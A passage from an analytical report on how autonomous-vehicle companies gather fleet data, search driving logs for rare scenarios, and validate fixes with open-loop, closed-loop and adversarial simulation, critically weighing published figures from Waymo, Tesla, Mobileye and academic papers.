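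The outside evidence is thin and old. In 2017, Electrek's *Tesla deploys new computer vision capability as it increases Autopilot data-gathering effort* reported that a hacker called verygreen had got into his own car's software and found that its network could recognise construction zones, a feature drivers did not yet have. Several owners had also noticed their cars uploading more data, though Electrek called these reports anecdotal. These findings make it fairly credible that Tesla runs networks in the background and collects footage. They don't show how often the triggers miss, how accurate the labels are or whether a retrained network still handles the old cases.

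Tesla's method is plausible on engineering grounds, and other companies do similar things. Abbaspour and colleagues note that the carmaker Rivian also learns from its customers' cars and collects lidar measurements from them. The loop very likely improves Tesla's networks to some degree, but only Tesla can measure how much each round improves them.

### What Mobileye and others do instead

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers, receives recordings from more than 8 million vehicles every day, according to its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026). But the company calls more data "necessary, but not sufficient", because most driving is ordinary and each extra mile adds less. It has built a tool called Meteor to do part of what Karpathy thought a person had to do. Meteor looks for a failure, proposes a cause (say, that the network overlooks small, low objects that blend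 into the road), searches the recordings for similar scenes and checks whether the network fails on those too. If it does, a second tool, Genario, generates artificial variations of the scene in different light and weather.

Meteor would be a real improvement on hand-written triggers if it works as Mobileye describes. But that description comes from Mobileye's announcement of its own product, and the company published no figures on how many of the causes Meteor proposes are correct. Mobileye also designed Meteor to look for recurring failures and ignore one-off combinations of rare conditions. That is reasonable for training, but it means the strangest cases have to be found another way.

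Wayve, which sells driving software to carmakers, relies more on synthetic data and on world models, networks that generate plausible driving scenes, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Waymo can test a new version of its software on old recordings in a data centre, as *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes, instead of running it silently in the cars. Its AI model, the Waymo Critic, also reviews the cars' driving and flags poor behaviour, so Waymo can find problems without comparing the software's choices with a human driver's. However, the Critic can only flag what it has learned to recognise as bad driving.

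### Supervised miles and driverless miles

For a decade, Tesla has cited the size of its fleet as an advantage in developing self-driving. In its 2016 plan, quoted in Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, the company estimated that regulators worldwide would want about 6 billion miles of driving before approving the technology, and said its fleet was learning from just over 3 million miles a day. At Autonomy Day in 2019, Musk said that no competitor had such a fleet and that he expected Tesla taxis to operate with nobody in them the next year.

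Elluswamy put Tesla's total at over 10 billion miles in June 2026. That had been the company's target for safe unsupervised driving, yet customers still had to supervise the software. The 2016 and 2026 totals may not count the same kinds of miles, but the record seems inconsistent with the idea that enough miles would produce full autonomy.

The argument for a large fleet is much stronger when it rests on variety. Only a very large fleet will film a car spinning into a barrier and bouncing back across the road often enough to train on it, and nobody can stage that safely. Elluswamy showed a Tesla that began to brake while the car in front was still sliding away from its path, and he credited the fleet's data. He also said Tesla first released the software in China without any Chinese training data. If so, a network trained on enough varied driving can handle roads missing from its training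 data, though a few selected videos cannot show how often it fails there.

Waymo objects that human supervisors resolve the situations that matter most before the software has to. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, the owner of a supervised car would have taken the wheel at a dead traffic light and driven across the junction. The recording would have shown an ordinary takeover, not a car stuck in the road for minutes or a whole fleet stuck at once, as Waymo's cars were. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because Tesla is trying to enter its market, but the power cut supports it.

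Supervised miles are still useful for developing driverless cars. Most of what a car has to learn, such as recognising a half-hidden stop sign or predicting a cut-in, is the same with or without a person in the driver's seat, and supervised cars can collect that data more cheaply and in many more places. The driverless miles that Waymo considers irreplaceable matter mainly for learning what happens after the point where a person would have stepped in.

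Tesla has started to collect those as well. By June 2026 it was running taxis with nobody inside in Austin, Houston and Dallas. In a clip from one of them that Elluswamy showed that month, a group of cyclists fell into the car's path, and the car swerved around them and returned to its lane. Shadow mode cannot produce this kind of record, because in that mode the software's choices do not control the car. But Tesla has driven too few driverless miles to say much about failures that occur once in tens of millions of miles.

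## Finding rare scenarios in driving logs

Waymo's driverless cars add about 50 million miles every quarter, or nearly 4 million a week. If they average 20 mph, almost 5,000 people would have to work full time to watch each week's driving once. Most of them would see nothing useful, because most driving is following a lane or waiting at a light. Developers therefore use software to search their recordings for unusual situations or for a chosen kind of situation, which engineers call scenario mining. Triggers in customers' cars also collect such situations, but they save only moments that engineers decided in advance to look for. With stored logs, a developer can search old driving again whenever it learns of a new problem.

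A search can return useless clips, which waste some of a reviewer's time, or it can miss clips that matter. Reviewers can measure the first error by counting the clips they reject. The second is much harder to measure, because someone has to watch the driving that the search did not return.

### Rules over tracked objects

The oldest method is to write rules. The robotaxi developer Motional described its version in *Technically Speaking* (2022). A large perception system in a data centre uses the recorded lidar, radar and camera data to label each object with its type, position, lane and speed. Software then computes hundreds of attributes from these labels and stores them in a database. To find cut-ins, an engineer searches the database for vehicles that moved from a neighbouring lane into the car's own lane within a certain distance, and gets back a list of clips.

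Rules take little compute to run, and an engineer can see why a clip matched. Their usual weakness is that a fixed threshold can miss relevant clips. Many rules use time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. In the earlier example of a Tesla catching up with a cyclist, the owner pulled out with three seconds to spare, so a rule that looks for times under two seconds would skip that drive.

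Rules also depend on the labels. If the perception system missed a mattress in the road, the database has no record of it and no rule can find it. If the tracking software loses a car behind a lorry and then treats it as a new car, a rule about one car changing lanes won't match. Noise can also create false matches, such as when a parked car seems to move because its recorded position jitters.

As with triggers, somebody has to think of a scenario before writing a rule to find it. Motional was boasting about its computing resources when it wrote that what its systems annotate is "limited only by our own imagination", but that limit is also a weakness of rules. For example, when Motional expanded to Santa Monica, its cars began to encounter many pedestrians carrying surfboards, which had not appeared in its data from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore.

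### Searching by similarity or plain description

Similarity search lets engineers find scenes without writing a rule. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. An engineer supplies an example picture, or a phrase such as "person carrying a surfboard" if the network has also learned from captions, and the computer returns the closest matches. Because a still image reveals little about movement, a search for a car overtaking a cyclist may also return a cyclist overtaking a car.

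*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) tested search programs on 10,000 plain-language descriptions written for 1,000 recorded drives of 15 to 20 seconds each. A program had to decide whether the described scene was in a drive and, if so, when it occurred and which road users it involved. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding the right objects at the right moments. Similarity search scored 17.2. A crude method that returned every object of the right type, such as every car for "car turning left", scored 19.2.

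The best method scored 50.1. It used a large language model to write a short program for each description, combining 28 ready-made functions for properties such as turning or being in front of something, and then ran the program on the tracked objects. The score rose to 64.8 with human-annotated tracks instead of the tracking software's output, so noisy tracks explained some of the errors but far from all. The method failed whenever a description needed something the functions did not cover, such as rain or darkness.

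Language models also make mistakes. Davidson and colleagues found that the models they used to write the benchmark often reversed a relationship, so that a search for bicycles in front of a car returned cars in front of bicycles. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, found programs with thresholds so strict that nothing matched, and others that selected the wrong type of object. Their system runs each program on real logs, summarises the results and has the language model correct the code. They also added a model that reads the camera images to find details that tracks don't show, such as the state of a traffic light or cargo on a roof. These changes, along with cleaner tracks and reworded descriptions, raised their score from 22.1 to 35.0.

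In the 2026 competition on this benchmark, the winning team scored 38.5 and Cao and colleagues came third with 36.4. These scores are lower than the 50.1 scored in 2025, but the benchmark probably became harder or its scoring stricter, since a basic version of the same approach scored only 22.1 even with a newer language model. *SMc2f*, another 2026 paper on the problem, describes a rapid shift in the field from hand-written queries to plain language.

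The benchmark is much easier than a real search in one respect, because most of its descriptions match something in the drive they are paired with. It therefore doesn't test how many false matches a system returns when the wanted situation is rare. For each description, Cao and colleagues' system also had to identify which moments matched, and it achieved a balanced accuracy of 77.2 per cent. This is the average of the share of matching moments it found and the share of other moments it correctly left out, so guessing would score 50. Suppose both shares were 77 per cent and the wanted situation occurred in one moment out of 1,000. In a million moments, the search would find 770 of the 1,000 matches but also return about 230,000 moments that don't match, so a reviewer would watch roughly 300 clips for each useful one.

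### Uncertainty and disagreement

In active learning, engineers use the current model to help choose its next training examples. They run it over unlabelled recordings and send the images with the least confident predictions to people for labelling. One might show an object that the model rated 51 per cent likely to be a cyclist and 49 per cent likely to be a signpost. Nobody has to describe in advance the situations they want to find. But the method can miss errors, because a model can be confident and wrong, as Autopilot probably was about the stop sign on Andy Weedman's billboard. A detector that misses an object also produces no confidence score for it.

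Developers can find some of these cases by comparing two models. Motional compares the perception system in the car with a larger one in the data centre, and adds every object that only the larger one detected to a training set. It also compares the paths the car predicted for other road users with the paths they took, which helps when the company enters a new city where people drive differently.

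*AIDE* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared a detector with a captioning model, which describes images in words and can therefore name things the detector has no category for. The system then searched the stored images by text for more examples of whatever the detector had missed. Two models that learned from similar data can make the same mistake, in which case the search returns nothing.

Ideally, developers would rank clips by how much each would improve the model. Methods for estimating this exist, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are All Data Necessary?* that most need repeated training or heavy calculation, which is impractical for the constant stream of recordings from a fleet.

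### Waymo's Critic

Waymo also searches its logs with the Critic, the model that reviews its cars' driving. The company says the Critic looks for a range of faults, from unsafe or illegal driving to jerky turns and uncomfortable braking. Waymo first trains a large version, then uses its output to train smaller ones that need little enough computing power to run on all of the driving. Waymo says the Critic reviews millions of road miles each week and tens of billions in simulation.

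When the Critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives for the same event and trains the driving software on them. It then tests the retrained software in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the fix worked.

Grading the driving can reveal problems in types of scene that nobody thought to search for. For example, the Critic can flag a car that hesitates for ten seconds at an odd junction. It is less likely to catch driving that looks fine but was lucky, such as a car passing smoothly at full speed while a child crouches behind a bin.

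Waymo's accounts of the Critic give no figure for how much bad driving it misses, how many of its flags are false alarms or how often staff overrule it. Waymo argues that without a good critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework", but it builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model does not recognise a type of hazard, the car may handle it badly and the Critic may not flag it. Waymo could measure how much the Critic misses by having people watch a random sample of the miles it passed, or by counting how many rider complaints concerned events it had already flagged.

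### How Waymo selected its long-tail dataset

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo researchers, is the most detailed public account of a large search. It describes how they selected 4,021 clips of rare situations and released them for research on end-to-end driving. Each clip is 20 seconds long and has footage from eight cameras. The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, but 4,021 20-second clips come to about 22 hours.

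They sorted driving into eleven categories and wrote criteria for all but the last.

| Category | Examples of what the search looked for |
|---|---|
| Construction | Closures that change the route; uniformed people directing traffic |
| Intersections | Turns with a poor view; other drivers breaking the rules; cable cars |
| Pedestrians | People who cross while hidden from view, or who behave unexpectedly |
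| Cyclists | A cyclist losing control; a group of cyclists |
| Cut-ins | A vehicle cutting aggressively across the car's lane |
| Debris | Animals, large boxes, broken glass, flooded roads |
| Special vehicles | Emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over |
| Multi-lane roads | Passing a blocked vehicle; merging on a freeway |
| Single-lane roads | Overtaking on a narrow road; an open car door |
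| Spotlight | Unusual objects found with Gemini |
| Others | Cases that fit none of the other categories |

For most categories, Waymo used rules to search the labels that its software automatically adds to driving logs. It used Gemini, a Google language model that can also process images, to search for unusual objects that the rules did not cover. The paper also describes the Spotlight scenes as manually selected, so people presumably chose them from Gemini's results.

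Xu, Lin and colleagues tested the search on 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. It returned 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent. Reviewers kept about 30 per cent of the selected material, or about 0.03 per cent of the original driving.

The 0.03 per cent figure is the share of driving that matched these criteria and passed review, though the paper treats it as the frequency of long-tail situations. Reviewers rejected seven in ten of the matches. The paper reports no check of the other 6.38 million miles, so the true share of difficult driving could be much higher.

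To show that its clips were unusual, the team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the rarity of scenes in several public datasets, and Waymo's scored highest. This is weak confirmation because a Gemini model had also helped select some of the clips.

### Scoring the selected scenes

Researchers often score a driving model by how far its planned path is from the one the recorded driver took. This works badly in rare scenes, where several responses may be reasonable, so Xu, Lin and colleagues had people rate alternative paths. The rater finds the earliest moment when the problem is visible, then chooses three possible five-second paths from a computer-generated set and scores each from 0 to 10. At least one path must score 6 or more.

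Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together. Taken literally, these rules give 8 points to a path whose only fault is a collision.

A model's planned path earns the rating *r* of a human-rated path if it stays within an allowed distance of it. Otherwise it scores *r* × 0.1^(*d* − 1), where *d* is the distance between the paths divided by the allowed distance. This ratio is calculated separately for sideways and lengthways distance, and *d* is the larger of the two. At about 25 mph or more, the allowed distance after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways, so a plan 1.2 metres to one side of a path rated 10 scores about 6.3. The scoring method takes the best match among the three rated paths, averages the results at three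 and five seconds, and sets a minimum score of 4.

This minimum makes averages look better than they are. In one of the paper's examples, the model turned right when all three rated paths turned left, and it still scored a 4.

Waymo's baseline, a simplified model built from Gemini Flash, scored slightly under 7.54 on the public leaderboard. Poutine, the best of the entries the paper discusses, scored 7.99. Its developers had used the rater-based score as the reward during training, so part of its lead may come from learning what the raters liked. The score measured something that distance from the driver's path did not, since the entry WayNet stayed among the closest to that path but had one of the lower rater-based scores.

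All of these scores are open-loop, because realistic simulation of the cameras would have cost the team too much.

### Whether selected data trains a better model

Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison between selected and random data. They started with a million samples from nuPlan, a public driving dataset, removed some of them and trained the same small model on the rest.

One method uses only the car's own path. It divides the ground around the car into a grid and counts the recorded path points in each cell. The entropy of the dataset is *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each cell's share of the points, and it is highest when the points are spread evenly. With two cells, an even split gives 0.69 and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. The method repeatedly draws a batch of samples and keeps those that raise *H* the most, which favours turns and swerves over waiting at lights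 and driving straight.

| Data removed | Score after removal by entropy | Score after random removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| 10% | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| 20% | 82.6 | 82.0 |
| 30% | 83.5 | 74.7 |
| 40% | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| 50% | 79.1 | 72.8 |

With 40 per cent of the data removed by entropy, the model performed as well as one trained on everything and scored 6.5 points higher than with random removal. With 10 or 20 per cent removed, there was almost no difference. Random removal also scored worse at 30 per cent than at 40, which suggests that chance can move these scores by several points. The team had shrunk the model to less than a tenth of its usual size, and a larger one might respond differently. The method also can't distinguish a car that drives straight past a child about to step out from one on an empty road, because both follow the same path.

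Evidence on rare scenes in particular is less conclusive. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) further trained an NVIDIA driving model and tested it in closed-loop simulation on 53 rare events. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen clips raised its average score from 0.534 to 0.716. Adding NVIDIA's collection of rare scenes raised it to 0.764, and adding a version of that collection with computer-generated side views instead raised it to 0.748. The rare scenes helped, but the random clips accounted for most of the improvement.

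The team added the rare scenes to the random clips but did not test adding the same number of random clips instead, so some of the gain may come from having more data. The collision rate fell from 11.1 per cent to zero, but that may mean a drop from two collisions to none, because the average rates for the models with this further training (11.1, 5.6 and zero per cent) all fit a total of 18 events.

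Liang and colleagues found that their search step raised average precision from 10.1 to 12.0 on types of object that were new to their model. Average precision is a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. A detector trained on human labels scored 24.1, so good labels mattered far more than the search. Waymo also saw a small gain when it trained on the long-tail clips, which raised its test model's rater-based score from 7.14 to 7.22.

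Selected data probably works better than the same amount of randomly chosen data, at least when a developer has far more driving data than it can use. The published gains are modest, and none of these studies shows how many failures a selected dataset prevents on the road.

### Situations nobody described

A search finds only what a person has described or a model has learned to recognize, and describing a scenario does not guarantee finding examples. Waymo's criteria include uniformed people directing traffic, but when Liu, Chen and colleagues examined complex intersections, they counted no cases of people directing traffic in the Waymo data and 62 in NVIDIA's. They also counted cases in which cones or closures overrode the lane markings, and found 52 in Waymo's data and 671 in NVIDIA's. When they added Waymo's scenes to the training data, the model's score improved for cyclists, unusual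 vehicles and work zones but fell from 0.747 to 0.699 at complex intersections. Waymo's dataset has many intersections but too few of the kinds in this test.

Davidson and colleagues could not describe many interesting interactions with their 28 functions, so they watched every video in their validation and test sets, which totaled less than two hours of driving.

A company with a large fleet could do the same only with a sample. Suppose Waymo's staff watched a random 10,000 miles every week, about 500 hours at 20 mph, looking for anything odd. A situation that occurs once in a million miles would appear in their sample about once every two years. By then, Waymo's cars would have met it nearly 400 times, though a rider, a resident or a crash might have alerted the company sooner.

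## Replaying and varying failures in simulation

After finding a failure, engineers rebuild the scene in simulation. They can test new software on it repeatedly without endangering anyone, and vary the scene to see which changes make the software fail again. But a simulation contains only what its builders put into it, so software can pass in simulation and still fail on the road.

### One late brake, replayed and varied

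Suppose a car is driving at 25 mph past a row of parked cars when a pedestrian steps out from between two of them, 18 metres ahead. The software takes 0.9 seconds to start braking, and the car misses the pedestrian only because he jumps back.

Engineers rebuild the scene from the car's log. Waymo described its procedure for takeovers in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. Its engineers load the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration from just before the driver stepped in, feed the software the recorded sensor data and simulate how the car would have moved if the driver had not taken over. They then check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of anyone else on the road.

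This check would find no collision in the pedestrian's case, even with the old software, because the recorded pedestrian still jumps back. If engineers change the simulation so that he keeps walking, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared hits him at about 8 mph.

Running the old software first also tests the reconstruction. If the old software brakes in time in simulation, the rebuilt scene lacks whatever delayed the braking on the road, so a pass by the new software doesn't show that the problem is fixed.

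If the new software starts braking after half a second, it stops the car about 3.5 metres short of the pedestrian. Engineers then change the car's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian comes into view. The table shows the outcome for the new software if he stays in the car's path.

| Speed of the car | Visible at 10 m | Visible at 14 m | Visible at 18 m | Visible at 22 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
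| 20 mph | Hits at 4 mph | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 25 mph | Hits at 18 mph | Hits at 6 mph | Stops | Stops |
| 30 mph | Hits at 26 mph | Hits at 20 mph | Hits at 10 mph | Stops |

With the new software, the car handles the original case but still hits the pedestrian if he comes into view 4 metres closer. No software could stop the car from 30 mph within 10 metres, because it needs almost 13 metres even if it starts braking instantly. A failure at that distance means the car was going too fast past the parked cars.

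Combining ten car speeds, ten distances and six walking speeds produces 600 scenes, even without rain or darkness. Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing programme keeps a permanent set of thousands of situations in which a car would probably need to brake or swerve urgently. Some come from human crashes, some from Waymo's own road testing, and others are fully synthetic. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company could not repeat a large number of these tests on a physical track for every software release.

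### What each kind of simulation can test

Open-loop replay works well for testing perception. Engineers can feed the recorded images to the new network and see whether it detects the pedestrian sooner. But if the new software would have acted differently, the recorded images no longer show what the car would have seen, which is also a limit of shadow mode. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop tests therefore cannot measure how errors accumulate, how road users affect one another or whether the software recovers from a mistake.

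In closed-loop simulation, the pedestrian no longer has to jump back if the car brakes earlier, and the driver behind has to react to that braking. Developers must decide how these simulated people behave. If the simulated driver always brakes in time, developers will never see the new software cause a rear-end crash in simulation. Waymo built a model of normal human behaviour from published research and its own studies, and acknowledged in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that the work was still in progress.

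When the car leaves its recorded path, the software also needs new sensor data. Sensor simulation calculates what the cameras, lidar and radar would have recorded from the new position. Some developers skip this step and give the planner a correct list of objects, or apply a correction factor for imperfect perception. In the parked-car scene, the list could include a pedestrian the real sensors could not yet detect, which would hide the failure being tested.

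Generative world models use a neural network trained on recorded driving to produce sensor data that responds to the car's actions. In February 2026 Waymo announced one built on Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo said the model generates matching camera and lidar data, and showed it producing scenes the company's cars had never recorded, such as an encounter with an elephant. Developers can use such scenes to test how the software responds to unusual events, but not to estimate how often those events happen. They also have no real recording of the event to check the generated lidar data against.

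### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Closed-loop tests can take hours for each model, and the same model's score varies between runs. Open-loop tests are quick and repeatable, so researchers have long used them to rank driving systems, usually by the average distance between the path a system plans and the path the recorded driver took.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven systems and found no reliable relationship between that distance and closed-loop driving. The system with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score. They measured the relationship with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Since a smaller distance is better, a useful test would score close to −1. They report −0.36, although the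 figures in their table give about −0.14. With seven systems, chance could easily produce either value. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a small network given only the car's speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, matched the best systems on a popular open-loop benchmark.

A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, instead scores what would happen if the car followed its plan for four seconds:

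score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

The overall score combines five measures. NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable road. Violating either can reduce the overall score to zero. The other three reward keeping a safe time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). Across eight systems, the overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving performance.

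That is a big improvement, but NAVSIM and closed-loop results still differ in ways that matter. SafeDrive had the best scores for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and it ranked third overall on NAVSIM. It fell to fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution, since the closed-loop benchmark penalises cars that drive too slowly. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop driving, compared with only 0.45 for collision avoidance. One reason is that all eight systems had similar collision scores, between 97.8 and 99.5.

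*iPad* (2025) reports a similar problem across 20 versions of one system. Versions with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. The developers suggested that this was because the recorded traffic in their replays, unlike real drivers, did not react to the car. A car that cuts in front of a recorded driver looks safe as long as the recording leaves room, even though a real driver might have had to brake or swerve.

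Some evidence does support open-loop scores. *DriveE2E* (2025) built tests from more complex traffic and found that the system with the largest open-loop error also drove worst in closed loop. It concludes that open-loop scores are informative if the scenes are hard enough, but that closed-loop tests are still essential. Wang and colleagues also cite a Waymo study in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fell as the company enlarged one family of models. A developer comparing versions of its own network may therefore learn more from open-loop scores than an outsider comparing companies, although the iPad result is a reason not to rely on this.

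All of these comparisons measure agreement between two kinds of computer test, so they don't show whether a system that drives well in closed-loop simulation will also drive well on the road.

### Fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona

Waymo tested its software in simulated copies of real crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Waymo was already running driverless taxis there. The study left out crashes without usable records, crashes on roads with limits above 45 mph and vehicles unlike Waymo's, such as motorcycles and heavy lorries, leaving 72 crashes. An outside engineering firm reconstructed them without knowing that Waymo was the client or what the reconstructions were for.

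The team then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. In 52 simulations it replaced the initiator, the driver whose unexpected move began the crash. In 39 it replaced the responder, who had to react to that move. Without further adjustment, the swap would often have prevented the crash just by changing when the car arrived. For example, a Waymo car would not have been speeding, so it would have reached the junction a few seconds later. The team therefore timed each simulation so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted, and started the Waymo car far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other party. The other party followed its reconstructed path and never tried to avoid the crash.

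When the software replaced the driver who initiated the crash, it avoided all 52 crashes. When it replaced the responding driver, it avoided 32 of 39 (82 per cent) and reduced the severity of four more. In those four, another driver turned left across the Waymo car's path, and the Waymo car's impact speed was 13 to 35 mph, compared with 39 to 51 mph for the original drivers. The other three were unchanged because another driver hit the Waymo car from behind.

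The perfect score as initiator is weaker evidence than it seems. The human initiators mostly ran red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned when they should have waited. Software that stays in its lane and obeys signals avoids those crashes through ordinary driving, and it never needed an urgent manoeuvre. That would be a real benefit on the road, but a set of human crashes cannot test for mistakes that only software makes, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledged.

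The responder results are a harder test and include ten pedestrians, all of whom the software avoided. But police records rarely described the other traffic, so most of the simulations left it out, along with any vehicles that might have hidden the pedestrian, which matters for the parked-car example. The team also used one reconstruction per crash and simulated the sensors' average performance, and the software avoided some of the junction crashes only narrowly. Even without these problems, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four.

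Two design choices biased the results against Waymo. Real drivers often brake or swerve before a crash, but the simulated drivers never did. The team also ran each simulation five times and reported the worst outcome, though the five runs hardly differed.

### The attentive-human model and the Santa Monica collision

The people in the Chandler crashes may have been drunk or distracted, so doing better than they did is a fairly low standard. Waymo also compares its software with NIEON ("Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. Waymo uses the model to estimate when such a driver would react, assuming that drivers react when events depart from what they expected.

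Waymo's researchers also ran the model on Chandler crashes, in a study first released in 2022 and published through SAE in 2026. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) report that Waymo's software prevented 12 of 16 simulated collisions, while the attentive-human model prevented 10. The software reduced serious-injury risk by 93 per cent and the model by 84 per cent. The result is more impressive because no real person is as consistently attentive as the model. But the software prevented only two more collisions than the model, and Waymo built both.

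The model appeared in news coverage after a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl crossing the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), she had got out of a car in a queue and walked quickly in front of that car and behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. She reported minor injuries.

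Waymo claimed in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The federal account confirms that the car braked from 17 mph but gives no speed at impact.

If the human and the software both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the gap between Waymo's two figures, 14 and 6 mph, implies a difference in reaction time of only about 0.3 seconds. That is believable, since software can react faster than people.

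The comparison is more doubtful on speed, because the modelled human also begins at 17 mph. NHTSA (2026) noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby during school drop-off, and a careful parent might have been driving more slowly. If the modelled human took a full second to react, the girl came into view about 9 metres ahead. A driver doing 12 mph with the same reaction time would have stopped about 1.5 metres short of her. The Waymo car was within the 25 mph limit, but it had left a 15 mph zone only about 40 feet earlier. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) also warned that comparing the software with a human was not simple.

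In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON that it developed with TU Delft, a Dutch university. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. ReD chooses whether to brake or swerve, and it can slow down before a danger appears. Running ReD through the Santa Monica scene from an earlier point would show whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can examine the method.

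NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of the collision on 28 January 2026. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report from November 2026, mentioned NHTSA's investigation but did not report an outcome.

### Searching for the dangerous cases

A grid of 600 variations covers only what engineers thought to vary, and random sampling of normal traffic produces mostly uneventful driving. Developers can instead train a model to control the other road users and reward it for causing crashes or near misses. This might reveal, for example, that the software brakes late when a van pulls out just before the pedestrian appears.

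In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained an adversary to control the simulated vehicles around an automated car. Most moments in traffic are no use for learning about crashes, so they kept only the dangerous ones in the adversary's training data. They then tested a real automated car among these simulated vehicles on physical test tracks. They reported that this measured safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than normal driving would.

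An adversary makes crashes far too common, so testers have to correct the crash rate. They multiply each crash by a weight, which is the probability of that scene in normal traffic divided by its probability in the test:

estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) Σ *c*ᵢ × *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of runs, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. Scene *x*ᵢ has probability *p* on the road and *q* in the test.

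Suppose a pedestrian steps out within 10 metres of a passing car once in 10,000 passes, and a tester makes this happen in half of 1,000 simulated runs. Each of those 500 runs gets a weight of 1/5,000. If the car crashes in 50 of them, the estimated rate is one crash in 100,000 passes. Without forcing the pedestrian to step out, the tester would need about 5 million runs to see 50 crashes.

The estimate depends on *p*. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the tester assumed, the true crash rate from this cause is ten times the estimate. Getting *p* right is hardest for the strangest scenes, because few recordings of them exist. The weights also cannot correct for scenes the adversary never tries.

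Simulated adversaries also tend to cause unrealistic crashes. When one swerves into the car for no reason and never brakes, engineers learn little, because their software could not have prevented the crash. *Advsim* and similar systems limit how far the other vehicles may depart from normal driving. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduces CrashSim, a generator that tries to reproduce the course of a human crash, in which a driver forms an intention, notices the danger, reacts and then collides.

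### Measuring realism

CrashSim's developers checked its realism by comparing its crashes with real ones on how long drivers took to react, how hard they braked and how often each of sixteen types of crash occurred. For five broader categories they used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and generated shares. If 60 per cent of real crashes happened at junctions and 40 per cent elsewhere, and the generator produced an even split, the distance would be 0.1. By these measures CrashSim's crashes resembled real ones more closely than competing generators' did. But the comparison used human drivers' crashes, and driverless cars may crash differently.

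Developers can also repeat a real drive in simulation and compare the two. Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving lorries, claimed in 2025 that its simulator was 99.7 per cent realistic, based on how closely its lorry's path in simulation matched its path on the road. If that means an error of 0.3 per cent in distance travelled, the simulated lorry would be about 9 centimetres out after 30 metres, which would be very good for testing steering and braking. But this is Waabi's own figure, and the average error over many drives can be small even when errors in rare moments are large. At 25 mph, a simulator that shows the software the pedestrian a tenth of a second too early gives the car an extra 1.1 metres to stop, which could change a result in the table from a collision to a pass.

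The worst errors come from leaving out the cause of a failure. Suppose low sun behind the parked cars washed out the camera image and caused the late braking. If the simulated images contain no glare, the old software will brake on time, and engineers who run it first will notice that something is missing. They can't check the hundreds of varied scenes this way, because none of those happened on the road. If all of them lack glare, the software can pass every one and still brake late in low sun.

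Some failures have causes outside the part of the system that a simulation covers. A simulator that runs only perception and planning would never have triggered the diagnostic check that shut down Pony.ai's test car in 2021. A simulation of one Waymo car at an unlit traffic light might show it waiting safely for remote assistance, but not what happens when a power cut makes hundreds of cars request it at once.

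## From a found failure to a released fix

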